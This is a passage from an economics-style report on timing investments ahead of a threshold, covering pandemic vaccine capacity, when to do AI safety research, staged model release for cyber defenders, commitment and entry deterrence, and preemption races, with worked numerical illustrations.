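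It is less clear that more money would have bought more capacity. Many experts believed in 2020 that the industry faced hard limits on how much it could build in time. If they were right, a country that ordered more would mostly have moved ahead of others in the queue. Ahuja and colleagues found that the world's net benefit was about twice as large if supply could expand. They pointed out that capacity at the end of 2020 exceeded early forecasts, and that Pfizer thought earlier investment in its supply chain would have helped. But Pfizer delivered only half of the 40 million doses it had projected for 2020, so paying for a factory did not guarantee that it would produce on time.

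The clearest case of backing the wrong vaccine was in Australia, where the government had agreed to pay about $1 billion for 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland. Early trials showed that it could cause false positive HIV tests, and the developers abandoned it. As of January 2021, Ahuja and colleagues counted it as the only heavily funded vaccine that had definitely failed, although they had expected several to fail. The total cost of unused capacity is hard to establish because governments did not publish their full contracts.

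The form of the contract affected who carried this risk. Suppose two companies each need $100 million to build a factory, and the first company's vaccine has a 50 percent chance of success while the second's has a 20 percent chance (own illustration). A government that pays only for success must offer $500 million to attract the second company. If it cannot tell the two apart, it must offer the first company the same amount, so it expects to pay $350 million in total. If it pays for both factories instead, it spends $200 million. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended that governments cover most of the building cost in advance and leave companies to pay the rest, so that those with no realistic chance would not apply. Many governments did something similar in 2020, while Pfizer built at its own risk and was paid only for doses.

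Both groups of researchers also recommended preparing before the next pandemic by stockpiling inputs or keeping adaptable factories ready. A bioreactor can make many vaccines, so a government can buy one without guessing which vaccine will work, and having it ready shortens the lead time for all of them. The evidence from 2020 supports such preparation less strongly than it supports building during a pandemic, because governments choosing vaccines that year were already in one and could see how much harm each month did. A government preparing for a disease that has not yet appeared must also allow for the chance that it never will.

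### When to do safety research

Research into preventing a disaster takes time too, and some of it is hard to do before anyone knows what the disaster will look like. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Ord's main argument for waiting is that people are nearsighted about the future. Work done decades ahead may solve a problem that never arises, whereas people working close to the time can see what is needed.

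He also identified kinds of work that are better done early. Changing the direction of a field is easier before it has settled on one. Researchers who improve their skills will do better work for the rest of their careers, and those who recruit others can multiply the work done later. On this view, people far from a threshold should mostly build up the field and steer it, and leave much of the detailed technical work until the problem is clearer.

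In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt put more weight on the chance that the threshold comes soon. He argued that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work earlier and on risks that might come early. Only work done before a risk arrives will count. Few people will have worked on a risk that arrives soon, so one extra person makes more difference to it than to a later risk, which many more people will have worked on.

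Suppose advanced AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving after the world has done 50 researcher-years of safety work, and a 90 percent chance of arriving after 1,000 (own illustration). Suppose also that each doubling of the total work adds the same benefit. The value of an extra researcher-year is then inversely proportional to the total. Work done now helps in both cases and is worth 0.1/50 + 0.9/1,000, or 0.0029. Work done later helps only if AI arrives late, and is worth 0.0009. Early work is therefore about three times as valuable, and more than two-thirds of its value comes from the unlikely case in which AI arrives early.

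If Ord's nearsightedness is added to the same example, later work is better when less than about 31 percent of early work turns out to be relevant. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of today's research will still apply to the systems that matter, which varies by type of research. Training a new researcher takes years and is useful under almost any outcome, so it should start early. A detailed test for a system that nobody has designed would probably be wrong if written now, and could take only months to write once the design exists. The case for waiting until there is something to study is also weaker than when Ord and Cotton-Barratt were writing over a decade ago, because researchers can now experiment on capable AI models.

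### A head start for defenders

The developer of a dangerous capability can give others time to prepare by delaying its general release. The AI company Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important open-source software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

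The number of flaws that defenders find is a poor measure of how much a head start helps, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a patch and users install it. The number of attacks prevented is also hard to know, since nobody can observe what attackers would have done without the head start.

As with vaccine factories, the time saved cannot exceed the time available. Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months (own illustration). After a six-month head start, an eighth of the original flaws are left. If another company releases an equally capable model after two months, half of the original flaws are left at that point, however long the first developer holds back its own model. Giving more defenders access would speed up the repairs but also make leaks and misuse of the model more likely.

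Defenders can safely wait for the developer's announcement to start work on the flaws if the head start is at least as long as their lead time. Few can count on having that long. The maintainer of a small open-source project may not get early access, and a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it. Such defenders have to start before the capability exists or accept a period of exposure after its release.

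## How an irreversible investment changes what rivals do

A rival company or state may change its plans when it sees what someone else has built, whereas a virus spreads the same way whether or not a government has ordered vaccine factories. An investment that looks wasteful on its own can therefore pay for itself through the rival's response, often only because the investor cannot get the money back.

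Having fewer choices can improve an actor's position. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. The buyer can make that limit credible by first making a legally binding bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

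In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described commitments, threats and promises as ways of visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs. Suppose a chip supplier picks one of two technical standards, and a device maker then chooses which standard to use. The table gives the maker's payoff first and the supplier's second. The numbers are Schelling's, and the firms are this report's illustration.

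| | Maker uses A | Maker uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier picks A | 2, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Supplier picks B | 1, 0 | 5, 2 |

The supplier picks A, knowing that the maker will do the same, and the maker earns 2. If the maker has already signed a contract that fines it 5 for using A, it will use B whatever the supplier does. The supplier then does better by picking B, and the maker earns 5. The fine lowered two of the maker's payoffs and raised none, yet the maker is better off by 3. A fine of less than 2 would have failed, because the maker would still have used A after the supplier picked it.

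### Conditions for a commitment to work

An investment can change what a rival does only if the actor makes it before the rival chooses and cannot undo it. The rival must also see the investment and understand what it means.

Schelling's examples show how such a commitment can fail. If the buyer and seller bargain by post, each may sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives, making a sale impossible. The buyer's bet fails if the seller can find the third person and pay him a small sum to cancel it. Schelling suggested betting with many people, so that including them all in the negotiation would cost too much. The other side also needs evidence, since a man can prove he has a loaded gun by showing it but not just by saying so. A robber who speaks only a foreign language cannot be talked into surrender because he does not understand his victims' threats. Even if the buyer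 meets every condition, an angry seller may refuse out of spite.

### Producing first

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output (own illustration). A firm that expects its rival to produce q earns the most by producing (12 − q)/2. If both choose at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16, and neither could earn more by changing its output alone.

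If one firm commits to its output first, it can predict how its rival will respond. If it produces x, the rival will produce (12 − x)/2, so the first firm earns x(12 − x)/2, which is largest when x is 6.

| Situation | Leader's output | Rival's output | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Leader commits first | 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
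| Leader cuts back after the rival settles on 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 13.5 |

Once the rival has settled on 3, the leader would like to cut back from 6 to 4.5, and the rival can foresee this. If the leader can still change its output until both firms start production, its announcement has no effect, and both produce 4. The leader would do even worse if it could still adjust after the rival had fixed its output, because the rival would then commit first and earn the 18.

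The leader could back its promise to produce 6 with a bond that it forfeits if it produces any other amount. Suppose the firms fix their final outputs at the same time. If the rival believes the promise and produces 3, the leader would gain 2.25 by cutting back, so the bond must exceed 2.25. But if the rival doubts the promise and produces 4, the leader would gain 4 by cutting back. With a bond of 3, the leader therefore produces 6 if the rival believes the promise and 4 if it does not. The bond must exceed 4 for the leader to produce 6 in both cases.

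### Capacity as the commitment

Firms rarely post bonds over their output, but they do build factories. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit 1979, published in a journal in 1980) examines how an established firm's decisions before entry shape what a newcomer expects after entry. In Dixit's model, a firm that has already paid for capacity can ignore that cost when it decides how much to produce, so it will want to produce more than a firm that still has to build. The chain store in Selten's example had made no such investment, so it had no reason to start a price war once the newcomer had entered.

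Suppose the price is 18 minus total output, each unit of capacity costs 6, and production is otherwise free (own illustration). A firm that still has to build earns 12 minus total output on each unit, as in the previous example. A firm that already has a plant has spent the 6 per unit and can't recover it by producing less, so when competing with a newcomer it would use up to 8 units of capacity if it had them. It can therefore build a plant with 6 units of capacity, count on the newcomer to expect full production, and earn 18 without posting a bond.

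The established firm may prefer to keep the newcomer out entirely. Suppose opening a business costs the newcomer a further 6.5. The newcomer would earn 9 before that cost against a plant of 6, so it would enter. It would earn only 6.25 against a plant of 7, so it would stay out. The established firm would then earn 35, almost the 36 it would earn if nobody else could enter.

In this example the firm runs all 7 units even though nobody enters. Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to AUEB's lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit traced this result to an equilibrium that was not subgame-perfect. A plant of 10 would deter a newcomer no better than a plant of 8, because the firm would not want to run the last two units after entry. Allen, Deneckere and colleagues (2000) found in *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* that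 idle capacity may still make sense when firms compete on price. In their model, deterrence effects arise because firms need time to build.

Dixit's argument depends on the cost being sunk. If the firm can resell part of its plant, it has a reason to shrink once a newcomer arrives. The table uses the same example to show how much the option to resell weakens the firm's position when it cannot keep the newcomer out.

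| Share of cost the firm can recover | Most it would produce after entry | Plant it builds | Its profit | Newcomer's profit before opening cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| 75% | 5 | 5 | 17.5 | 12.25 |
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

A firm that could recover half of its investment would still have the whole advantage of moving first, but to deter a newcomer, the investment must be harder to recover. The newcomer will expect the firm to run a plant of 7 at full capacity only if the firm could recover no more than a quarter of the plant's cost.

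Building first can also backfire if a plant is expensive to keep open. *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1996) adds fixed costs that a firm can avoid by closing. A newcomer can then build a plant so large that the established firm leaves the market. To prevent this, the established firm typically has to build less at the start, and the higher the avoidable costs, the less it can build.

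### When building less is better

Once a monopolist knows that it can't keep a rival out, or that doing so would cost too much, it invests instead to change the nature of the competition and earn more after entry, according to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare. This may mean investing less than it would if the rival couldn't see the investment.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, classified investments by whether they make a firm tough or soft. An investment makes a firm tough if it leads the firm to compete harder and so lowers the rival's profit, and soft if it does the reverse. A large plant usually makes a firm tough. A base of loyal customers can make it soft, because cutting prices to win new customers would also mean charging the loyal ones less.

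| Aim and type of rival | If investment makes the firm tough | If investment makes the firm soft |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rival out | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") |
| Live with a rival that backs down when challenged | Invest more ("top dog") | Invest less ("lean and hungry look") |
| Live with a rival that fights back when challenged | Invest less ("puppy dog") | Invest more ("fat cat") |

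Rivals that compete on quantity usually produce less when the leader produces more, as in the examples above, while rivals that compete on price usually respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products, and each sells 12 minus twice its own price plus the other's price (own illustration). Production costs 3 a unit, so both charge 6 and earn 18. One firm can buy a machine that cuts its production cost to zero. If the rival kept its price at 6, the machine would add 22.5 to the firm's profit. But the rival knows that a firm with lower costs will charge less, so it lowers its own price to 5.6, and the machine adds only about 20.7. If the machine costs 21, the firm should not buy it and should let the rival see that it hasn't.

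The classification is less general than the table suggests, because it assumes the investment has no direct effect on how the rival responds (von Ungern-Sternberg, 1999, *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*). For example, if the results of a firm's research leak to its competitor, the competitor's costs fall too, and knowing whether the two compete on price or quantity is no longer enough to classify the case.

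An actor preparing for a capability threshold often finds a rival's likely response the hardest part to judge. If a laboratory doubles its computing capacity, a small competitor may respond by working on something else, and a large one by doubling its own capacity.

### When the rival cannot see clearly

A rival may have only a rough idea of what an actor has built. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight error in what the second mover observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

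The earlier example of two firms with no costs shows why. Suppose the leader can choose an output of only 6 or 4, and the rival receives a report of that choice that is right 99 times in 100 (own illustration). If the rival is certain the leader will choose 6, it will treat a report of 4 as a mistake and still produce 3. The leader can then earn 20 by choosing 4, instead of 18 by choosing 6, so the rival was wrong to be certain. If the rival is instead certain the leader will choose 4, it will treat a report of 6 as a mistake and produce 4. The leader then earns 16 from an output of 4 and 12 from an output of 6, so it chooses 4, as the rival expected. This is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and it gives the leader no advantage.

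van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends crucially on ruling out randomised choices. In the example, there is another equilibrium in which the leader chooses 6 about 98.9 percent of the time. A report of 4 is then nearly as likely to be false as true, so the rival responds to it by producing about 3.5. This is just enough to make the leader indifferent between 4 and 6. It earns about 17.97, almost the full 18. According to Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, Bagwell had himself noted that such an equilibrium exists when errors are rare enough. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to more players. They showed that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game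 without errors survives approximately when errors are small.

The same problem arises if the rival can observe the leader's choice perfectly but has to pay a little to do so. A rival that is sure what the leader has chosen won't pay to look, and a leader that nobody is watching has no reason to keep its commitment. Morgan and Várdy's *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that the leader then earns no more than if its choice were invisible. However, commitment regains its value in their model if the players are not perfectly rational.

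Huck and Müller (1998) tested Bagwell's result in the laboratory. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, they had people play three versions of a game like his, each with a different quality of signal. They found no support for his result among experienced players and some support for the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour. The published paper, from 2000, reports four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

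The experiment makes it hard to argue that small errors destroy commitment in practice. It gives less reason for confidence about a threshold that actors face only once, because they can't gain experience beforehand. An analyst who sees an unexpected satellite photograph must decide whether the photograph or the prior belief is wrong, without having been in that situation before.

### Evidence from chemicals, airlines and casinos

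Successful deterrence is hard to detect. If an established firm has frightened off every newcomer, its market may look just like one that nobody wanted to enter.

Lieberman (1987), in *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry*, studied 38 chemical products and found that established firms rarely built excess capacity to deter entry. This counts against Spence's model more than Dixit's, because in Dixit's model a firm that deters entry uses its whole plant. But Lieberman also found that newcomers and established firms generally invested in similar ways. That is harder to reconcile with Dixit's model, since one would expect a firm trying to deter entry to build earlier or larger than a newcomer.

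The chemical companies did sometimes respond after a newcomer had arrived. *Postentry Investment and Market Structure in the Chemical Processing Industries* (Lieberman, 1987), a companion study of 39 products, found that established firms in concentrated industries invested faster after a newcomer entered, but invested less when another established firm expanded. They were apparently willing to accommodate one another but not newcomers. Investing faster after entry could not prevent that entry, but it might discourage the next newcomer.

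In the airline industry, researchers can observe a threat of entry before the entry happens. Once the low-cost carrier Southwest serves both airports on a route, it becomes much more likely to start flying between them soon. Goolsbee and Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, found that airlines already flying these routes cut fares significantly. Over half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it had started flying the route. They made no such cuts on routes from competing airports that Southwest didn't serve, so a general fall in fares cannot explain the result.

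The airlines' aim is less clear. An airline can raise its fares again the next day, so a cut is a poor commitment unless it has a lasting effect. It might build customer loyalty, and in a 2004 draft Goolsbee and Syverson found suggestive evidence of this in the use of frequent-flyer programmes. A simple reading of Dixit would predict that airlines added capacity, but they found only weak evidence of that. In the published study, they describe the evidence as mixed on whether the airlines wanted to deter Southwest or prepare to operate alongside it.

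The best evidence for deterrence through capacity comes from American casinos. Cookson's *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (2018) uses data on plans to open new casinos, including plans that failed. Existing casinos expanded when someone planned to open a competitor nearby. An average expansion of 2,300 square feet was associated with a 6.8-percentage-point higher chance that the plan would fail. The existing casinos expanded only when it was uncertain whether the newcomer would open. If they had just wanted to compete better after it opened, we would expect them to have expanded even more readily when it was certain to open.

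An existing casino may still have expanded where it knew that a competitor's plan was already in trouble, which would make the deterrent effect look larger than it was. Cookson also stresses that deterrence works especially well when newcomers face other serious barriers. The casino study nevertheless shows that building capacity can be a realistic way to deter rivals, while the chemical studies suggest that firms do not use it routinely. A casino floor nearly meets Schelling's conditions, since a competitor can walk in and measure it, and the owner cannot move it to another town.

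### Chips, factories and laboratories

Most of what an actor might buy ahead of a capability threshold is less firmly sunk than a casino floor. An AI company that buys computer chips can sell them, rent them out or use them for other work. The chips lose value as faster ones appear, so more of their cost is sunk each year, but they also become less useful for staying ahead. A rival that hears about the order learns that the company could train a large model, but learns much less about whether it will.

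Money spent on the building that houses the chips and on its power connection is harder to recover, because the owner cannot move them. Rivals can also see a large site in satellite photographs. But the owner can lease the space to another company, so building the site commits it to little more than having computing capacity there or finding a tenant. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study this kind of partial commitment, in which a leader can narrow its choices without settling on one.

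A factory that can make only one product comes closest to the plant in Dixit's model. The adaptable bioreactors that economists recommend for pandemics can be switched to another vaccine, which makes them better insurance but weaker commitments. The weaker commitment doesn't hurt a government preparing for a virus, but a company trying to convince a competitor that it will stay in a market might do better with the less flexible factory.

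Research spending is sunk but hard for rivals to see. A laboratory cannot recover the wages it paid for a failed experiment. Its rivals can count its buildings and job advertisements without learning what it has found. It could publish its results to prove its lead, but this would help rivals catch up. Its scientists can also move to another project or to a rival.

Long contracts have the same weakness as the house buyer's bet. A data-centre owner might sign a twenty-year agreement to buy electricity, with a heavy penalty for leaving. If other customers want the electricity, the supplier may let the owner leave for much less than the penalty. A rival therefore has to consider both the penalty and what the supplier would want later.

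Even a fully sunk investment cannot influence a rival that learns of it too late. If a rival commits to building its own data centre before it learns about the leader's, the two have in effect chosen at the same time. In the quantity example, a leader that produces 6 while its rival, unaware of this, produces 4 earns only 12, instead of the 16 it would have earned if it had not tried to lead. An actor that builds in order to influence a rival should therefore make the investment visible before the rival commits, even if it would rather keep its other plans secret.

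## Races to move first

A leader that builds or commits first gains only if its rival cannot move earlier. When either side could lead, each has a reason to move before the other, and the race may use up the entire benefit of leading. This is easiest to see when the prize is private, meaning that the winner keeps it and each side bears only its own losses.

In 1981 the economist Jennifer Reinganum modelled two firms deciding when to adopt a technology that cuts their production costs. As Hoppe explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002), the cost of adopting falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the first firm to adopt takes business from the other. Both firms choose their dates at the start and cannot change them.

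Suppose, with all amounts in millions of dollars, that the technology costs 100·e^(−0.2t) in year t, which is 100 now, 37 in year five and 14 in year ten (own illustration). The interest rate is 10 percent. A firm earns 10 a year while it is the only adopter, 4 a year once both firms have adopted, and nothing before it adopts. The firms' total earnings below are net of adoption costs and discounted to today.

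A firm that adopts second, in year s, gets 4 a year forever, which is worth 40 on the day it adopts. Its payoff is

F = 40·e^(−0.1s) − 100·e^(−0.3s)

This is largest when s is about 10.1, and the follower then earns 9.7. The best date is the same however early the leader adopted. A leader that adopts in year t, expecting the other firm to follow in year s, earns

L(t) = 100·[e^(−0.1t) − e^(−0.1s)] + 40·e^(−0.1s) − 100·e^(−0.3t)

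The first term is the leader's profit while alone, the second is its profit after the follower arrives, and the third is the cost of adopting. L(t) is largest, at 16.6, when the leader adopts in year 5.5. In Reinganum's equilibrium, one firm therefore adopts in year 5.5 and the other in year 10.1, and the leader earns 6.8 more than the follower.

The follower would like to take the leader's place, but it cannot do so by adopting just before year 5.5. The leader is committed to adopting then, so the two firms would share the market almost from the start and the follower would earn only 3.8.

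### When firms can change their dates

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) removes firms' power to commit to an adoption date. In its model, each firm sees at once when the other adopts and can respond, so the leader's plan to adopt in year 5.5 whatever happens is no longer credible. If its rival has just adopted, the leader would earn 3.8 by adopting anyway and 9.7 by waiting until year 10.1, so it waits.

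The rival can foresee this. If it adopts shortly before year 5.5, it has the market to itself for more than four years and earns almost 16.6. But the first firm can foresee that too, and adopt slightly earlier. The table shows how early this can push adoption.

| First adoption (year) | Cost of adopting | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −5.5 | 9.7 |
| 2.7 | 59 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
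| 4 | 45 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| 5.5 | 33 | 16.6 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 20 | 14.0 | 9.7 |
| 10.1 | 13 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

As long as the leader would earn more than the follower, the firm due to follow gains by moving slightly before the leader. Before year 2.7, the leader would earn less than the follower, so neither firm wants to lead. The first adoption therefore happens in year 2.7, when the leader and follower would earn the same. Economists call this rent equalization. According to Hoppe, identical firms each have an even chance of being the leader.

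The threat of preemption costs the leader 6.8 and gives the follower nothing. The leader gets 2.8 more years of profit, worth 18.9 today, but pays 25.7 more for the technology. Customers may gain from having the technology sooner, but the firms' profits do not include that gain.

Most real rivals fall between these two models. Hoppe points out that fixing the dates at the start is equivalent to an infinitely long information lag, while Fudenberg and Tirole assume almost no lag. Suppose both firms expect firm A to adopt in year 5.5 (own illustration). Firm B gains by jumping ahead only if A finds out in time to postpone. If the monitoring lag is two years, B has to adopt by about year 3.5 and would earn 13.5, so it still jumps ahead. If the lag is three years, B has to adopt by about year 2.5 and would earn 8.7, less than it would earn by following. Any lag longer than about 2.8 years protects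 A, so watching a rival more closely can make a race worse.

Firm A could also protect its adoption date with a contract that penalises it for adopting late. The penalty would have to exceed 5.9 in today's money (9.7 minus 3.8). But Firm B could sign one too, and each firm would want to sign first.

### When both can afford to wait

Preemption is not inevitable, even between rivals that can respond to each other immediately. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt together at a late date. This equilibrium exists if neither firm could earn more by adopting earlier.

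In the example, a firm that adopts first can earn 16.6, against 9.7 from the best joint adoption, so the firms do not wait together. Now suppose each firm already earns 3 a year while neither has adopted, with everything else unchanged (own illustration). If both wait until year 17, each earns 31.2, including the existing profits. A firm that adopted first would earn at most 30.6, by adopting in year 7.3, so neither does. Leading is less attractive because the leader gives up the 3 a year it was already earning. Its rival also responds quickly, in year 10.1, because after losing its existing business it gains 4 a year by adopting, rather than 1. In this example, both firms wait if the existing profit is above about 2.8 a year.

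The same two firms could still end up racing. If each expects the other to adopt at the first opportunity, one of them adopts in year 2.7 and both earn 16.8, little more than half what they would earn if both waited. Fudenberg and Tirole argue that when one equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, it is the most reasonable one to expect. That is plausible for two firms that know each other's costs and have watched each other for years, but less so for rivals who each suspect that the other is about to move, since a firm that waits alone earns less than one that joins the race.

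Fudenberg and Tirole showed that the equal-earnings result does not generally extend to races among three or more firms. Tsay (2012), in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, also found that Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions do not guarantee that the preemption equilibrium exists in their continuous-time games. Anyone applying the result has to check that it holds in their case.

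### When it is better to be second

Preemption stops a leader from earning more than a follower, because the follower would move first instead. The leader can still earn less, because it cannot make its rival go first. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) studies firms whose product improves the longer they wait to release it. In one kind of equilibrium, the first firm enters early with a basic product and has the market to itself for a while. The second enters later with a better product and earns more in total. The first firm can choose its most profitable entry date without fear of preemption, because its rival prefers to wait.

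Hoppe describes her later work with Lehmann-Grube on a similar model, in which firms always race to be first if improving quality costs them nothing. There is a second-mover advantage only when research is expensive enough, because a firm that waits must keep paying for it.

Being second is also better when the second mover can learn from the first mover's risk. In another of Hoppe's models, nobody knows whether a technology works until one firm adopts it, so the leader pays before finding out, while the follower pays only if it works. In the adoption example without existing profits, leading is worse than following at every date if the technology has less than about a 68 percent chance of working (own illustration). Hoppe found that a small fall in the chance of success can even raise both firms' earnings, because it turns a wasteful race into a waiting game.

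Some evidence suggests that pioneers often do badly. Golder and Tellis, whose work Hoppe reviews, studied 50 markets and found that almost half of the pioneers failed and that later entrants were more successful on average. Earlier studies had left out the pioneers that did not survive, which made moving first look more profitable.

### When the prize is uncertain

In the model of a single investor, uncertainty about a project's value is a reason to wait. When two identical firms compete for a prize that goes to whoever invests first, that reason disappears, because a firm that waits may lose everything. One of them will invest as soon as it can expect any profit at all. But *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) showed that a rival can also make firms wait longer than they would alone.

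In her model, two firms can each pay a fixed cost to start research on the same invention. The value of the patent fluctuates at random. Once a firm has started, it has a constant chance per year of making the discovery, and the first to succeed takes the patent. Starting first therefore improves a firm's chance of winning but does not guarantee it.

When one firm starts research, the second firm's research becomes less valuable because the leader may win the patent, which tends to keep the second firm out. But waiting also becomes riskier, because the patent could be gone at any time, and this tends to bring the second firm in sooner. A firm that starts early may therefore have only a short time alone before the other firm joins the race.

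The table uses Weeds's formulas to show how valuable a patent must be before a firm starts a project (own illustration). Each project costs $100 million and has a 5 percent chance of success per year. The interest rate is 4 percent, and the patent's value has no trend. A firm without a rival would just break even if it started when the patent was worth $180 million.

| Volatility of patent value | Firm without a rival ($ million) | First of two rivals ($ million) | Second of two rivals ($ million) |
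|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 360 | 220 | 447 |
| 40% | 672 | 1,045 | 1,045 |

At 20 percent volatility, the fear of preemption makes the first firm start earlier and removes most of the margin that a single firm would demand. At 40 percent, the option to wait is worth more, and neither firm wants to start a race that would end it for both. Both wait until the patent is worth over a billion dollars, then start together. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack for most of the race and sprint near the end.

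The two firms wait too long even when judged only by their combined profits. If a single company owned both projects, it would start one when the patent was worth about $735 million and keep the other in reserve until the patent was worth about $1,570 million. The rivals wait longer to start the first project and then run both at once.

As in the adoption model, joint waiting is only one possible equilibrium. At 40 percent volatility, one firm could still start at about $320 million only because it expects the other to do so, which Weeds calls "attack as a means of defence". In her numerical results, joint waiting becomes more likely when volatility or interest rates are higher, and less likely when research succeeds faster. Rivals who each need many years of uncertain research to reach a threshold therefore have more reason to hold back than rivals who could cross it soon after starting.

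A little more uncertainty can also make the first mover adopt a technology earlier. Mason and Weeds (2000), in *Networks, Options and Preemption*, found that this can happen when the technology becomes much more useful as others adopt it too. A leader whose rival might move first adopts as soon as leading is as good as following, rather than waiting for its own best moment, so the usual argument for delay need not apply to it.

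### Hidden progress

Firms in these models can see whether a rival has moved, but they may know much less about how close it is to moving. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that improve their inventions in secret. Improvements arrive at random times and vary in size. Each firm pays to continue its research and can end the race at any time by patenting what it has.

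If two rival firms could see each other's progress, a firm with a modest invention would file for fear that its rival was about to. The rival, knowing this, would file even earlier, with an even more modest invention. Secrecy delays filing because neither firm knows whether the other is close to it. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's equilibrium, each firm files once its invention passes a standard. The standard falls over time because the longer the race has gone on, the more likely the rival is to have something worth patenting.

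Researchers found that, under some regularity assumptions, races last longer on average when progress is hidden. Leaks can therefore make firms patent smaller advances. Even when progress is hidden, races are shorter than they would be if the firms shared their gains, provided each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention. Stronger patents may have the opposite effect to leaks, because they raise the value of a better invention as well as today's. When research is costly compared with development, a firm may prefer to wait for the better one.

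Similarly, according to Hoppe, Hendricks found in 1992 that uncertainty about a rival's ability to innovate delays the first adoption in Fudenberg and Tirole's model and lets the first mover keep part of its advantage.

### When one side is clearly ahead

So far, the rivals have started level. If one is visibly ahead, the other may give up. Hopenhayn and Squintani summarise a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers in which firms take turns making costly steps towards a finish line, and one firm quits as soon as the other is ahead.

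Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each step costs 1 (own illustration). Firm A needs one more step to win and firm B needs two. If it is B's turn, B can spend 1 to draw level, but A will then win on its next turn and B will have lost its money, so B stops. With no pursuer, A can take the last step whenever it likes. If the technology is getting cheaper or better, A may well wait, which would slow the race.

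This depends on the laggard having no chance of catching up. In a second paper, from 1987, Harris and Vickers made the length of each step uncertain, and the laggard no longer quit immediately. In the example, suppose each attempted step costs 1 but succeeds only half the time. If B keeps trying, it wins about 22 percent of the time. Its expected prize is 2.2 and its expected spending is 1.8, so it stays in the race and A has to keep trying too. If B needed three steps, it would win only about 7 percent of the time and do better to quit.

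The lead needed to end a race depends on how easily the laggard could overtake. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small head start is enough to preempt all rivals. In their analysis, this depends on whether a firm with a longer expected time left until discovery can leapfrog the leader.

Whether a laggard gives up also depends on what the loser gets. A laggard is most likely to give up when the winner takes everything. In the adoption example, the follower earns 9.7 even though it arrives over seven years after the leader, so a large lead delays it without driving it out.

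### Evidence from presses and a laboratory

Preemption is hard to observe, because a firm that adopts early may simply have found the technology profitable. Hoppe cites one study that comes close to isolating it, in which Genesove examined American daily newspapers deciding whether to buy offset presses between 1964 and 1967. In towns where one of two newspapers had closed, the survivor was less likely to adopt than it would otherwise have been. This is consistent with rivalry hastening adoption, but a town that has lost a newspaper may also be a worse place to invest in a press. Karshenas and Stoneman studied computer-controlled machine tools in Britain and found little evidence that the number of earlier adopters or a firm's place in the order of adoption affected when it adopted.

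Anderson and colleagues avoided these problems by creating a race in the laboratory. In their 2008 draft, 72 students chose when to invest in a fluctuating project that could vanish, as in the earlier experiment on waiting. Each student drew a private cost between 50 and 80. For the first ten rounds, each had a project to themselves. For the next 25, they competed in random groups of three, and the first to invest received the project's value minus their own cost while the others received nothing. Without rivals, half of the students would have done best to wait until the value was 50 percent above cost, and the other half until it was 80 percent above.

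In theory, competition should almost eliminate the difference between these conditions. A student with two rivals should invest when the value reaches roughly two-thirds of their own cost plus a third of 80. If their cost is 50, they should invest at about 60, whereas a student without rivals should wait for 75 or 90. The competing student can still demand a small margin because the rivals' costs are hidden and probably higher.

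| Condition | Median value at investment, alone | Median value at investment, two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Best margin 50% | about 80 | 66–67 |
| Best margin 80% | about 87 | 66–67 |

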